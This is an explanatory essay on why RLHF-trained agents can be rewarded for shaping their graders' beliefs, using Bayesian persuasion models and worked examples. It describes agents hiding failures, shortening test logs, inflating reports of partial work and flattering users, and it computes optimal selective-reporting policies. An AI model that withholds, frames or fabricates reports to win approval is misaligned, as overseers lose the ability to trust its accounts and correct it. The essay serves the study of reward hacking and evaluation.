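# Incentives for learning agents to shape the beliefs of the humans who grade them

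## How an agent comes to be paid for its grader's beliefs

Developers often train an AI system by having someone judge its output and then adjusting the system to produce more of what the judge rates highly. The judge rarely sees everything. A person reviewing a program may read the system's summary, glance at a log of test results, and form an opinion on whether the program works. The reward depends on that opinion, so the system can be rewarded for a broken program that the reviewer believes works. Information economics, which concerns parties who know different things, has long studied arrangements of this kind. Its models give conditions under which the informed party gains by controlling what the other party sees.

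The agent is the informed party that produces work or reports (economists call it the "sender"). The grader (the "receiver") is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose belief about the work sets the reward. The state is the fact the grader cares about but cannot see directly, such as whether a program is correct. The prior is the probability the grader assigns to the state before reading the report, and the posterior is the revised probability afterward. The agent's reporting policy is the rule, possibly random, it uses to turn what it knows into what the grader sees. The grade function gives the reward for each posterior. The state therefore affects the grade only through the report and the posterior that the report produces.

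### A coding agent and its reviewer

Suppose a coding agent submits work that has a 0.3 probability of being correct. The agent has run the tests, so it knows whether this work is correct. The grader knows only the 0.3 probability before reading the agent's report, and approves the work if the posterior probability that it is correct is at least 0.5. The agent receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. A sensible grader would choose the 0.5 threshold if approving broken work and rejecting good work were equally bad.

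Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(correct | report) = P(report | correct) × P(correct) / P(report)

Suppose the test log is clean for 90 percent of correct jobs and, because the tests miss some bugs, for 20 percent of broken ones. Then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of all jobs are correct and have a clean log, while 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 are broken and have a clean log. A grader who sees a clean log should believe that the work is correct with probability 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and approve it. After a log with failures, the posterior is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. Weighted by how often each log appears, the two posteriors average exactly 0.3, which is the prior. The same is true whenever a grader applies Bayes' rule with the right numbers. The grader may become more or less confident about a given job, but the average posterior over all jobs equals the prior.

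If the agent reports nothing, the posterior stays at 0.3 and the grader rejects everything. If the agent fully discloses the state, the grader approves the 30 percent that is correct, so the expected reward is 0.3. The persuasion gain is the expected reward under the agent's best reporting policy minus this full-disclosure reward. With the imperfect log, the agent already gets an expected reward of 0.41, even though the grader reasons correctly, and it would get more with a log it designed to win approval.

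### Where human judgement enters training

Agents usually come to be rewarded for their graders' beliefs through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. In its standard form, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so they can score any new output without asking a person. The language model then writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now combine this feedback with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations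 behind the company's rewards.

The standard model of RLHF assumes that a person prefers output A to output B with probability σ(β[G(A) − G(B)]). G is the true value of an output, β measures how reliably choices follow value, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. With enough comparisons, the choices determine G up to an added constant, which is all that training needs. This works if the person sees everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition. In its model, the grader sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the values expected under that belief. If what happened fully determines what the grader observes, RLHF then learns how good events look to the grader.

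In the coding example, if correct work is worth 1 and broken work 0, the expected value of a job is the grader's posterior probability that the work is correct. With β = 5, a grader prefers the job with the clean log (0.66) to the job with the failing log (0.05) about 95 percent of the time, even when both programs are broken.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that installs graphics drivers by typing commands. When the installation fails, the assistant can discard the error messages. A person who sees no errors cannot tell whether the installation failed or was never attempted. If they take the lack of errors as a good sign, they will rate a hidden failure higher than a visible one, and the assistant will learn to hide errors.

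Something similar happened with ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were released together, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Before launch, OpenAI had tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this test had the same weakness as the new reward because both relied on users' approval.

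### Incentives that need no intention

"Incentive" suggests someone who wants something. For a learned policy the word can mean less. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training. The simplest learning rule makes this concrete. Let the agent choose report r with probability p(r), and let each report have an adjustable score that raises or lowers this probability. If R(r) is the reward for the report and R̄ the average reward over all reports, the expected push on the score of r at each training step is proportional to

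p(r) × [R(r) − R̄]

Suppose that when the work is broken, the agent shows the complete log 95 percent of the time, which gets a reward of 0, and a log that stops before the failures 5 percent of the time, which gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.05, so the push on the shortened log is 0.05 × 0.95, or about +0.05, and the push on the complete log is about −0.05. The formula has no term for truth or for the agent's aims, so the shortened log becomes more frequent for as long as the grader keeps approving it.

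*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training does to an AI system's motives, generalises the point. Computations inside a model gain influence when they lead to rewarded behaviour, and very different motives can lead to the same behaviour. A model that shortens logs from a habit of brevity and one that shortens them to get bad work past the reviewer receive the same reinforcement. The formula also implies that a report the model never tries, with p(r) = 0, gets no reinforcement, however high its reward would have been. The essay gives this as a likely reason why many models finish training without some of the tricks that would have raised their reward.

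To see whether a training arrangement gives an agent reason to influence a belief, one can draw it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, one kind of node marks the agent's decision and another the reward it maximises. For the coding agent, once the work is finished, the diagram is a single line:

```
state  - - ->  report  ---->  posterior  ---->  grade
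             (decision)                       (reward)
```

The dashed arrow means that the agent observes the state before choosing. Everitt and colleagues then ask, of any variable X, whether the agent's expected reward would change if X alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else stayed as it was. In symbols, with U for the reward and X_d for the value that X would take under d, there is an "instrumental control incentive" on X if

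E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy, given what the agent has observed. They prove that a diagram leaves room for such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the reward. The path above runs through the posterior, so an incentive on the grader's belief is possible.

If instead a hidden set of tests pays the agent, and the tests are accurate, the picture changes:

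```
report  ---->  posterior

state   ---->  grade
```

The report still moves the grader's belief, but no path leads on from the belief to the reward.

RLHF doesn't match either drawing exactly, because in the last stage of training the reward usually comes from the reward model and no person reads the report. Everitt and colleagues discuss a comparable case, a system that recommends posts to a user. Rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks, removes its incentive to change the user's opinions. With a fixed reward model, the agent likewise can't increase its reward by changing a live reviewer's beliefs. But developers fitted that model to reviewers' choices, so it reproduces the effect that a shortened log has on a reviewer and still scores the log highly. For this reason, a model standing in for a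 person counts as a grader.

The path criterion does not distinguish an agent that misleads its grader from one that does good work and reports it truthfully, because both earn their reward through the grader's belief and have the same diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not give the relative strength of incentives. The persuasion gain partly fills this gap by measuring how much more the agent can earn than it would by telling the grader everything it knows.

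According to Carroll and colleagues, an agent might not act on an incentive because it has limited data, too little training or low capacity, or because it converges on a merely adequate policy. Manipulative behaviour can also appear without any incentive, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative text from the internet.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for a third concept, intent. An agent intends an outcome of its action when some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the coding agent shortens its log, and the grader would have believed in the work even after seeing the complete log. If showing the complete log would then be just as good for the agent, it shortened the log to produce the belief. If it would still shorten the log, to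 stay under a length limit, the belief was a side effect. The paper proves that intent in this sense has the same graphical condition as the control incentive, so the agent cannot intend to produce the grader's belief in a setting with no path through that belief.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related notion for language models, reward-seeking, which is how far a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can earn high reward without reward-seeking. To measure it, the researchers train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader's preferences and compare what the copies do. In one OpenAI training run, the model's sensitivity to these beliefs tended to rise as training went on. Knowing whether a model is reward-seeking helps predict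 what it will do when its grader changes. A model that writes short logs out of habit may keep writing them, whereas a reward-seeking model will look for whatever the new grader approves.

### Withholding, framing, fabricating

An agent with one failing test out of twelve can withhold the failure by leaving that test out of the log, which changes the evidence that reaches the grader. It can instead report the failure but frame it, opening with "eleven of twelve tests pass" and describing the twelfth as an edge case, which changes how the grader forms a posterior from the same evidence. Or it can write that all twelve passed, which is fabrication because the actual test results did not produce that evidence.

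Agents can do much of the harm without fabricating anything. *DecepEval (2026)* is a benchmark that tests AI agents for deception with and without an inducement. In some of its cases, agents ran into an explicit constraint partway through a task and then delivered a final report that made partial progress look like completion. The recipient sees only that report. One of these agents recorded a security procedure, revoking login credentials, as completed when it was not, which shows how close an omission can come to a false statement in practice.

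Research on deceptive reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction. The survey *AI Deception (2025)* separates dissimulation, a passive form of deception, from simulation, which is more active and aggressive. Withholding is a kind of dissimulation and fabricating a kind of simulation, but framing doesn't fit neatly into either category. In that research, however, the designers write the manipulation of an observer's beliefs into the agent's objective. In RLHF, the incentive to manipulate arises without anyone writing it in, because the grader's view is limited.

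### What decides whether the agent gains

Whether an agent gains by shaping its grader's beliefs depends on how the reward varies with the grader's posterior. If the grader gives the full reward once the posterior reaches 0.5, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 earns the whole reward and raising it further adds nothing, so the agent does well to bring many jobs just up to the threshold. If the reward instead equals the posterior, the agent has nothing to gain on average, because posteriors average to the prior of 0.3 under any reporting policy, provided that the grader applies Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities.

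The proviso is a strong one, because the right numbers include the agent's reporting policy. In the earlier example, the grader expects a clean log from 20 percent of broken jobs. If the agent has learned to produce one for 80 percent of them, the grader still computes a 0.66 probability that the job worked and approves it, while the correct figure is 0.27 / 0.83, or about 0.33. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value closes if the grader knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, which they call unrealistic. Their graders compare expected values, so the reward is linear in the posterior. If graders instead approve work above a threshold, the agent can gain even when the grader knows its policy.

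Economists' models also differ in what the agent can show the grader. An agent can write anything in a summary, but it may be able only to withhold, not forge, a log cryptographically signed by the testing machine. Kamenica (2019) reviews Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance, and observes that this commitment gives the sender more power than other models of communication do. He adds that the same outcomes arise if the sender publicly chooses how much it will privately learn and then decides what to reveal through messages the receiver can verify.

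Lastly, the grader may rerun the tests on some of the jobs, which adds an arrow to the diagram directly from the state to the grade. How much this offsets the path through belief depends on how often the grader checks and how much the agent loses when the grader finds broken work.

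## When selective reporting pays against a grader who knows the policy

An agent may gain from selective reporting even when the grader knows exactly how the agent chooses its reports and can discount them accordingly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with a model in which the grader knows the agent's full reporting policy and reasons perfectly.

In the model, as Kamenica's later review describes it, the agent first chooses a reporting policy, and the grader sees which one it chose. Chance then determines the state, the policy produces a report, and the grader reads it, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. The agent can't suppress or alter the report. In the original example, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and must by law disclose the results to a judge, who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt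 is 0.3. The coding agent faces the same problem, since its work has a 0.3 chance of being correct and its reviewer approves at 0.5. A grader whose posterior is exactly 0.5 is indifferent and, by assumption, approves.

### Which posteriors the agent can produce

The grader's posteriors average to the prior under any policy, as they did with the test log, and Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution with this property "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that some reporting policy produces any Bayes-plausible distribution the agent might want. Let q be the prior, and suppose the agent wants the grader to hold posterior p₁ with probability w₁, p₂ with probability w₂ and so on, where these average to q. It can send report s with probabilities

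P(s | correct) = w_s × p_s / q

P(s | broken) = w_s × (1 − p_s) / (1 − q)

Each set of probabilities sums to 1 over all reports because the posteriors average to q. Applying Bayes' rule to report s gives back p_s.

This makes the agent's problem much simpler. It can choose a distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior and work backward to a reporting policy, instead of searching through every possible log and summary. It also needs no more distinct reports than the grader has actions. If several reports all lead to approval, the agent can replace them with the single word "correct", and the grader will still approve.

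### Winning approval 60 percent of the time

With a threshold at 0.5, all posteriors below 0.5 earn a reward of 0. The agent should therefore lower them all the way to 0, which lets the higher posterior occur more often. Posteriors above 0.5 earn no more than 0.5 does, so the agent should set the higher one at 0.5. Posteriors of 0 and 0.5 average to the prior of 0.3 if the higher one occurs 60 percent of the time. The agent therefore reports "correct" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1 when the work is correct and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7 when it is broken.

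Of 100 jobs, 30 are correct, and the agent reports all of them as correct. It also reports 30 of the 70 broken jobs as correct and admits that the other 40 are broken. The grader approves the 60 jobs reported as correct. With full disclosure, the grader would have approved only 30, so the persuasion gain is 0.3 per job.

The grader gets 70 jobs right, approving the 30 correct ones and rejecting 40 broken ones. With no report it would have rejected everything and been right about the 70 broken jobs, so the reports haven't improved its accuracy. The imperfect test log described earlier gets the agent less approval (41 percent), but a grader who uses it is right 83 percent of the time.

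No policy can get more than 60 percent of the jobs approved, because at least half of the work that the grader approves must be correct, and only 30 jobs in 100 are. If the agent reported half of the broken jobs as correct, the grader would put the probability that a job reported as "correct" really is correct at 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, and would reject everything. Admitting that 40 jobs are broken makes the other 60 reports credible enough for the grader to approve. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, so that the rest are more willing to buy.

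The grader never holds a mistaken belief in this example. When it reads "correct", it assigns a probability of 0.5, and half of those jobs are correct. The agent gains because it knows which half is correct and designs a report that doesn't distinguish the two halves.

The same reasoning applies at other thresholds. If approving broken work is nine times as bad as rejecting good work, a sensible grader approves only when the work is at least 90% likely to be good. The agent can then pass off only 1/21 of the broken jobs, and its approval rate drops to 1/3, barely above the 30% it would get under full disclosure. The grader still gains nothing from the reports. Without them it would wrongly reject 30 good jobs in 100, and with them it wrongly approves about 3.3 broken ones, each nine times as bad. A more lenient grader, with a threshold of 0.4, lets the agent pass off 9/14 of the broken jobs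 and so learns less about each one. This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's broader finding that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much information they share.

They also prove that the agent could not earn more in any other communication game, so 60 percent is also the limit for an agent that can't commit to a policy. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), language models that give advice usually can't make such a commitment.

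### The best reward as a concave closure

The same reasoning works for any grade function g(p). Suppose the agent splits the grader's belief between two posteriors. Its expected reward is then the height, directly above the prior, of the straight line joining the two points on the graph of g. The best the agent can do is the highest such line. Tracing that height for every possible prior gives the concave closure of g, the smallest concave function that never falls below g. For the threshold grade it looks like this:

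```
grade
1.0 |         *==========
0.8 |       /
0.6 |     x
0.4 |   /
0.2 | /
0.0 *=========o
    0     0.3 0.5       1.0   posterior
```

The double lines show the grade function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5. To the left of the jump, the concave closure is the slanted line, and x marks the agent's best reward at a prior of 0.3. The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. One concern at the time was that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the country's arsenal.

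Writing V for the concave closure, the persuasion gain is

V(q) − [(1 − q) × g(0) + q × g(1)]

The expression in brackets is the reward under full disclosure, when the posterior is always 0 or 1. (Kamenica and Gentzkow subtract g(q), the reward with no report, so for the threshold example their gain is 0.6 where the gain here is 0.3.)

As q varies, the bracketed expression traces a straight line from g(0) to g(1). When the state has only two values, the agent can beat full disclosure only if g rises above this line somewhere, because otherwise g's concave closure doesn't rise above it either. If g does rise above the line at some posterior p*, the agent can gain at any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Its reports sometimes leave the grader at p* and otherwise leave the grader certain that the work is broken, if q is below p*, or certain that it is correct, if q is above p*.

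### Linear, convex and threshold grades

If the grade is linear, g(p) = a + bp, the expected reward is a + bq under any reporting policy, because posteriors average to q. The persuasion gain is therefore zero, and the agent has no reason to either hide or reveal anything.

A strictly convex grade curves below the line. For every posterior strictly between 0 and 1,

g(p) < (1 − p) × g(0) + p × g(1)

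The average of the right-hand side over posteriors is the reward from full disclosure, so any policy that sometimes leaves the grader uncertain earns strictly less.

If the grade is a strictly concave function of the grader's belief, then by Jensen's inequality the agent does best to report nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's terms, the agent doesn't benefit from persuasion, but it still gets a higher grade on average than it would by telling the grader the truth.

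The threshold grade is neither convex nor concave. At a posterior of 0.5, it gives a reward of 1, while the line between its endpoints is at 0.5, so the agent gains from selective reporting. The table gives the expected reward for each kind of grade at a prior of 0.3.

| Grade | No report | 60 percent policy | Test log | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
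| Convex, p² | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Concave, √p | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Selective reporting can help an agent when the grader uses a threshold, because the grade is constant on each side of it. Bad news doesn't hurt the agent if the grader was going to reject the work anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise this by showing that some report is better for the agent than silence if there is information the agent would want to share and small changes in belief around the prior leave the grader's action unchanged. When the grader has a finite number of actions, the second condition holds at almost every prior.

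The gain can become very small when grades are finer. Suppose the grade is the posterior rounded to the nearest quarter, with ties rounded up. The agent then aims for posteriors of 0.125 and 0.375, which are graded 0.25 and 0.5, and its average grade is 0.425, a gain of 0.125. Rounding to the nearest hundredth reduces the gain to 0.005. Always rounding down removes the gain, because the grade never exceeds the posterior.

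Disagreement among graders can also smooth out a threshold. If each job goes to a random grader and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a job with posterior p wins approval with probability p. The agent then faces a linear grade even though each grader uses a threshold. Thresholds spread only between 0.4 and 0.6 help much less, because the agent can aim for a posterior of 0.6 and win approval half the time, still well above 30 percent.

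The curvature can also come from what the agent wants, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician sets the policy at E[ω], her best estimate of the ideal level ω, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist prefers αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed level above 1 and α measures how closely the lobbyist's preference follows ω. If the lobbyist's loss is the squared distance from this preferred policy, the lobbyist's payoff is (2α − 1) × (E[ω])² plus terms whose average no study can change. The payoff is convex in E[ω] for α above 1/2, so the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study, and concave for α below 1/2, so the lobbyist commissions none. This choice does not depend on how far ω* is above 1.

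All the results above assume that the grader knows the reporting policy. If the grader is wrong about the policy, even a linear or convex grade can reward misleading reports.

Whether selective reporting pays also depends on the grader's prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, so the politician's payoff is linear in the bureaucrat's expectation. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and so expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, and expects 1.7. The politician therefore expects average effort to be 1.1 under full disclosure, 1.7 with no disclosure, and 1.8 with a pilot test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. The test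 lowers effort to 1.5 if the benefit is 1.5 and raises it to 1.83 otherwise, and the politician gives the second outcome a probability of 0.9.

Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more states, such a test exists for almost every pair of differing priors. An agent's average reward during training depends on how often each state really occurs. A reviewer with outdated beliefs about the base rates can therefore give the agent a reason to report selectively, even if the grade is linear and the reviewer knows the policy.

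### When the agent can improve its work

Now let the share of correct work, q, vary, and suppose the grader knows it. With a threshold at 0.5, the agent's best approval rate is

min(1, 2q)

When fewer than half of the jobs are correct, the agent can report one broken job as correct for each job that is actually correct. When at least half are correct, the grader approves everything by default, and the agent does best by withholding anything that would change the grader's decision.

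If the agent raises its share of correct work, q, from 0.3 to 0.5, its expected reward increases by 0.4, twice the increase under full disclosure. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds nothing, whereas under full disclosure it would add 0.4. An agent that fails half the time therefore has the same expected reward as one that never fails. The grader is right with probability max(q, 1 − q), the same as without reports.

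Here the grader can see how good the agent has become. Boleslavsky and Kim (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, consider what happens when effort is hidden. In their example, a school announces a grading policy, a student decides whether to work, and a firm hires the student if it thinks the student is skilled with probability at least 0.5. Working costs the student 0.2 and leads to skill with probability 0.3, while a student who shirks never becomes skilled. A job is worth 1 to both the school and the student. If the school gives a good grade to every skilled student and to a fraction x of unskilled ones, the student will work only if

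0.3 + 0.7x − 0.2 ≥ x

which means that x can be at most 1/3. At the 3/7 that would otherwise be best for the school, the student would do better to shirk. The school therefore inflates less. The student gets the job with probability 8/15 instead of 0.6, and the firm's posterior after a good grade rises from 0.5 to 9/16. The firm now judges about 77 percent of students correctly and benefits from the grades.

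Competition can reverse the effect on quality. *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2012) models two schools that invest in teaching and then choose grading policies. An evaluator, who sees how much each school invested, awards a single prize to the graduate who seems more likely to have high ability. There is no fixed threshold beyond which more quality stops helping a school, and a school that has invested more also has more room to inflate its grades. Both schools choose grades that only partly reveal ability, but they invest more than they would if grades revealed it fully, and the evaluator is often better off as a result. The published version, *Grading Standards and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015), observes that evaluators in this situation rely less on grades and more on the school's quality.

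### How much a misaligned agent's reports can help the grader

In the 60 percent example, the grader gains nothing from the reports. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a human could gain from a misaligned AI when the state has many parts. They represent the state as a string of n bits. Each bit could stand for a module of a program, with 1 if the module works and 0 if it fails. The grader marks each module as working or failing and wants to mark as many correctly as possible. The agent knows the whole string and wants as many modules as possible marked as working. As before, it commits to a reporting policy that the grader knows.

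Let R₀ be the expected number of correct marks without any report. It is at least n/2, since the grader can always choose the likelier value for each module. Let R_max be the most the grader can get under a reporting policy that is optimal for the agent. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀) / 2

and therefore that R_max / R₀ is at most 3/2.

The proof starts by adding the two parties' payoffs. A working module can give both of them a point, but a failing module can give a point to only one, because marking it "working" gives the agent a point and the grader none. The two expected payoffs therefore add up to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of working modules, so the grader can expect at most n + P minus what the agent secures. For a single job with a prior of 0.3, the agent secures 0.6, so the grader gets at most 1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, the same 70 percent as before.

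The next step is to find a reward the agent can always secure. After seeing the true string, the agent draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the grader both, without saying which is real. The grader considers each equally likely to be real, so any module that works in either string has at least a 0.5 chance of working, and the grader marks it as working. The agent's best policy must get at least as much reward as this one, so subtracting this policy's reward from n + P gives the bound.

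If the modules work or fail independently, the agent can apply the 60 percent trick to each separately, and R_max equals R₀. With ten independent modules, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the grader marks seven correctly on average with or without the agent's report. The benefit stays small when the modules are nearly independent. If every string has at least (1 − η) times the probability it would have under independence, the ratio R_max/R₀ is at most 1 + 2η.

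Correlation between modules can help the grader, because a report that changes the grader's belief about one module also changes its beliefs about others. In an example by Yachbes and Tardos with six modules, the grader marks 3.1 correctly on average without a report and 3.9 with one. The ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, which rules out 5/4 as a general upper bound. One of the agent's four reports leaves the grader certain about four of the modules, including two that fail. The policy as a whole is still worthwhile for the agent because it earns an average of five "working" marks out of six.

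These are upper bounds on the grader's benefit. A ratio of at most 3/2 means the report can improve the grader's accuracy by no more than half, and it may not improve it at all. R_max also assumes that when several policies are equally good for the agent, the agent picks the one that is best for the grader. The grader is guaranteed only R₀, since a grader who knows the policy can always ignore the report.

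No prior reaches the 3/2 ceiling. The formula gives 3/2 only when R₀ is n/2, meaning every module has an even chance of working. In that case, the agent can have every module marked as working without reporting anything, and the grader gains nothing. The best possible bound lies somewhere between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

With several agents, the user can be guaranteed a minimum payoff. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several misaligned AI models, and treats fixing and deploying a model's weights as a commitment to a policy. It assumes that some weighted sum of the models' payoffs, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own payoff. If a perfectly aligned model could have taught the user the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does about as well as with that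 model. In one example, a doctor consults several diagnostic models, each of which favours a different manufacturer's drugs. Averaging the payoffs cancels the biases and leaves the models' shared interest in treating the patient well. Coding agents rewarded only for approval do not meet the weighted-sum assumption. None of their payoffs depends on whether the work is correct, so no weighted sum of them does either.

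## When the grader misjudges how reports are produced

The graders in the previous section knew the agent's reporting policy, and under a linear grade that knowledge removes the persuasion gain. People who grade trained systems rarely know the policy, and training can change the agent's behaviour without changing how they interpret a clean log. Lang and colleagues analyse what RLHF rewards in this situation. In their model, the grade is linear in the grader's belief, so a policy can look better or worse than it is only if that belief is wrong.

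### The return the grader thinks it sees

Call a complete record of what happened a trajectory, and let G(s) be the true return of trajectory s, meaning its total value to the grader. The grader sees only an observation o, such as a log, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each trajectory that could lie behind it. These probabilities form the belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. For the coding agent with the imperfect test log, the matrix is:

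| What the grader sees | Correct, clean log | Correct, failing log | Broken, clean log | Broken, failing log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Failing log | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

The grader values an observation at the average return of the trajectories behind it, weighted by the probabilities in its row. If trajectory s produces observation O(s), its observed return is

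G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories s′. If correct work is worth 1 and broken work 0, a broken job with a clean log has a true return of 0 and an observed return of 0.66.

If each trajectory always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the observed return, G_obs, up to an added constant. Training therefore maximises J_obs, the average observed return of the trajectories that a policy produces, when it should maximise J, their average true return. A policy here covers everything the agent does, including both its work and its report. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a common variant of RLHF without a separate reward model.

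This can happen even when the grader reasons well. B can be any set of probabilities, including those of a perfect Bayesian with a prior over the policies the agent might be following. Such a grader is right on average over the policies in its prior, but it can be badly wrong about one of them. Training favours policies the grader overrates.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each trajectory, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

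E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At least one of the two is always zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaging over the trajectories of a policy π gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

A follow-up, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), uses the right-hand side as its measure of evaluation error. This measure can be zero even when the grader is wrong about individual jobs. When the coding agent produces logs in the way the grader expects, average overestimation and underestimation are both 0.12, so the measure is zero. If the agent learns to produce clean logs for 80 percent of broken jobs, overestimation rises to 0.38 and underestimation stays at 0.12. J_obs rises from 0.30 to 0.56, while J stays at 0.30.

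A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, and overjustification if its Ē⁻ and J are both lower. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value so that the grader underrates it less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going over last week's work. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

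Let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and π_obs one that maximises J_obs but not J. Their main theorem is that π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. Switching from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows, and by the equation above Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ grows by the same amount. Either Ē⁺ has risen, which together with the higher J_obs makes deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ has fallen, which together with the lower J makes overjustification.

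The theorem covers only policies that lose true value, J. The agent that cleans up the logs of broken jobs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, but if the grader cares only about whether the code works, the cleanup doesn't change J and the theorem doesn't apply. In their example of concealment, Lang and colleagues assume the grader dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one lowers J.

Overjustification also covers more than long-winded reporting. In a simplified version of one of the paper's appendix examples, action a is worth 10 and action b is worth −10, but the grader can't tell them apart and thinks them equally likely. Action c is worth 6, and the grader recognises it. The grader values a at 0, so RLHF selects c. Compared with choosing a, underestimation falls from 10 to 0 and true value from 10 to 6. This is overjustification, although the agent has explained nothing and has only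 avoided a good action that the grader can't distinguish from a bad one.

### Hiding a failed installation

The assistant that discards error messages, mentioned earlier, is the first of two examples that Lang and colleagues work through in full. The agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and success adds 10 while failure subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation normally, so that the log shows the result, or suppress error messages, so that the log doesn't show a failure. The grader dislikes a hidden failure more than a visible one, by an amount r.

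When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the grader believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure and with probability 1 − h that it never tried. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Silence has an observed return of 1 − h(5 + r). RLHF therefore prefers suppressing errors to logging them when

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so a grader who is 80 percent sure that silence conceals a failure still rewards the concealment. This is because a visible failure is certain, while silence leaves a 20 percent chance of something much better. The threshold falls as the grader's dislike of hidden failures grows, reaching 1/2 at r = 5.

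For p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, the agent's options compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers | True return, J | Observed return, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last option, which the grader overestimates by 1.5 on average. This is deceptive inflation.

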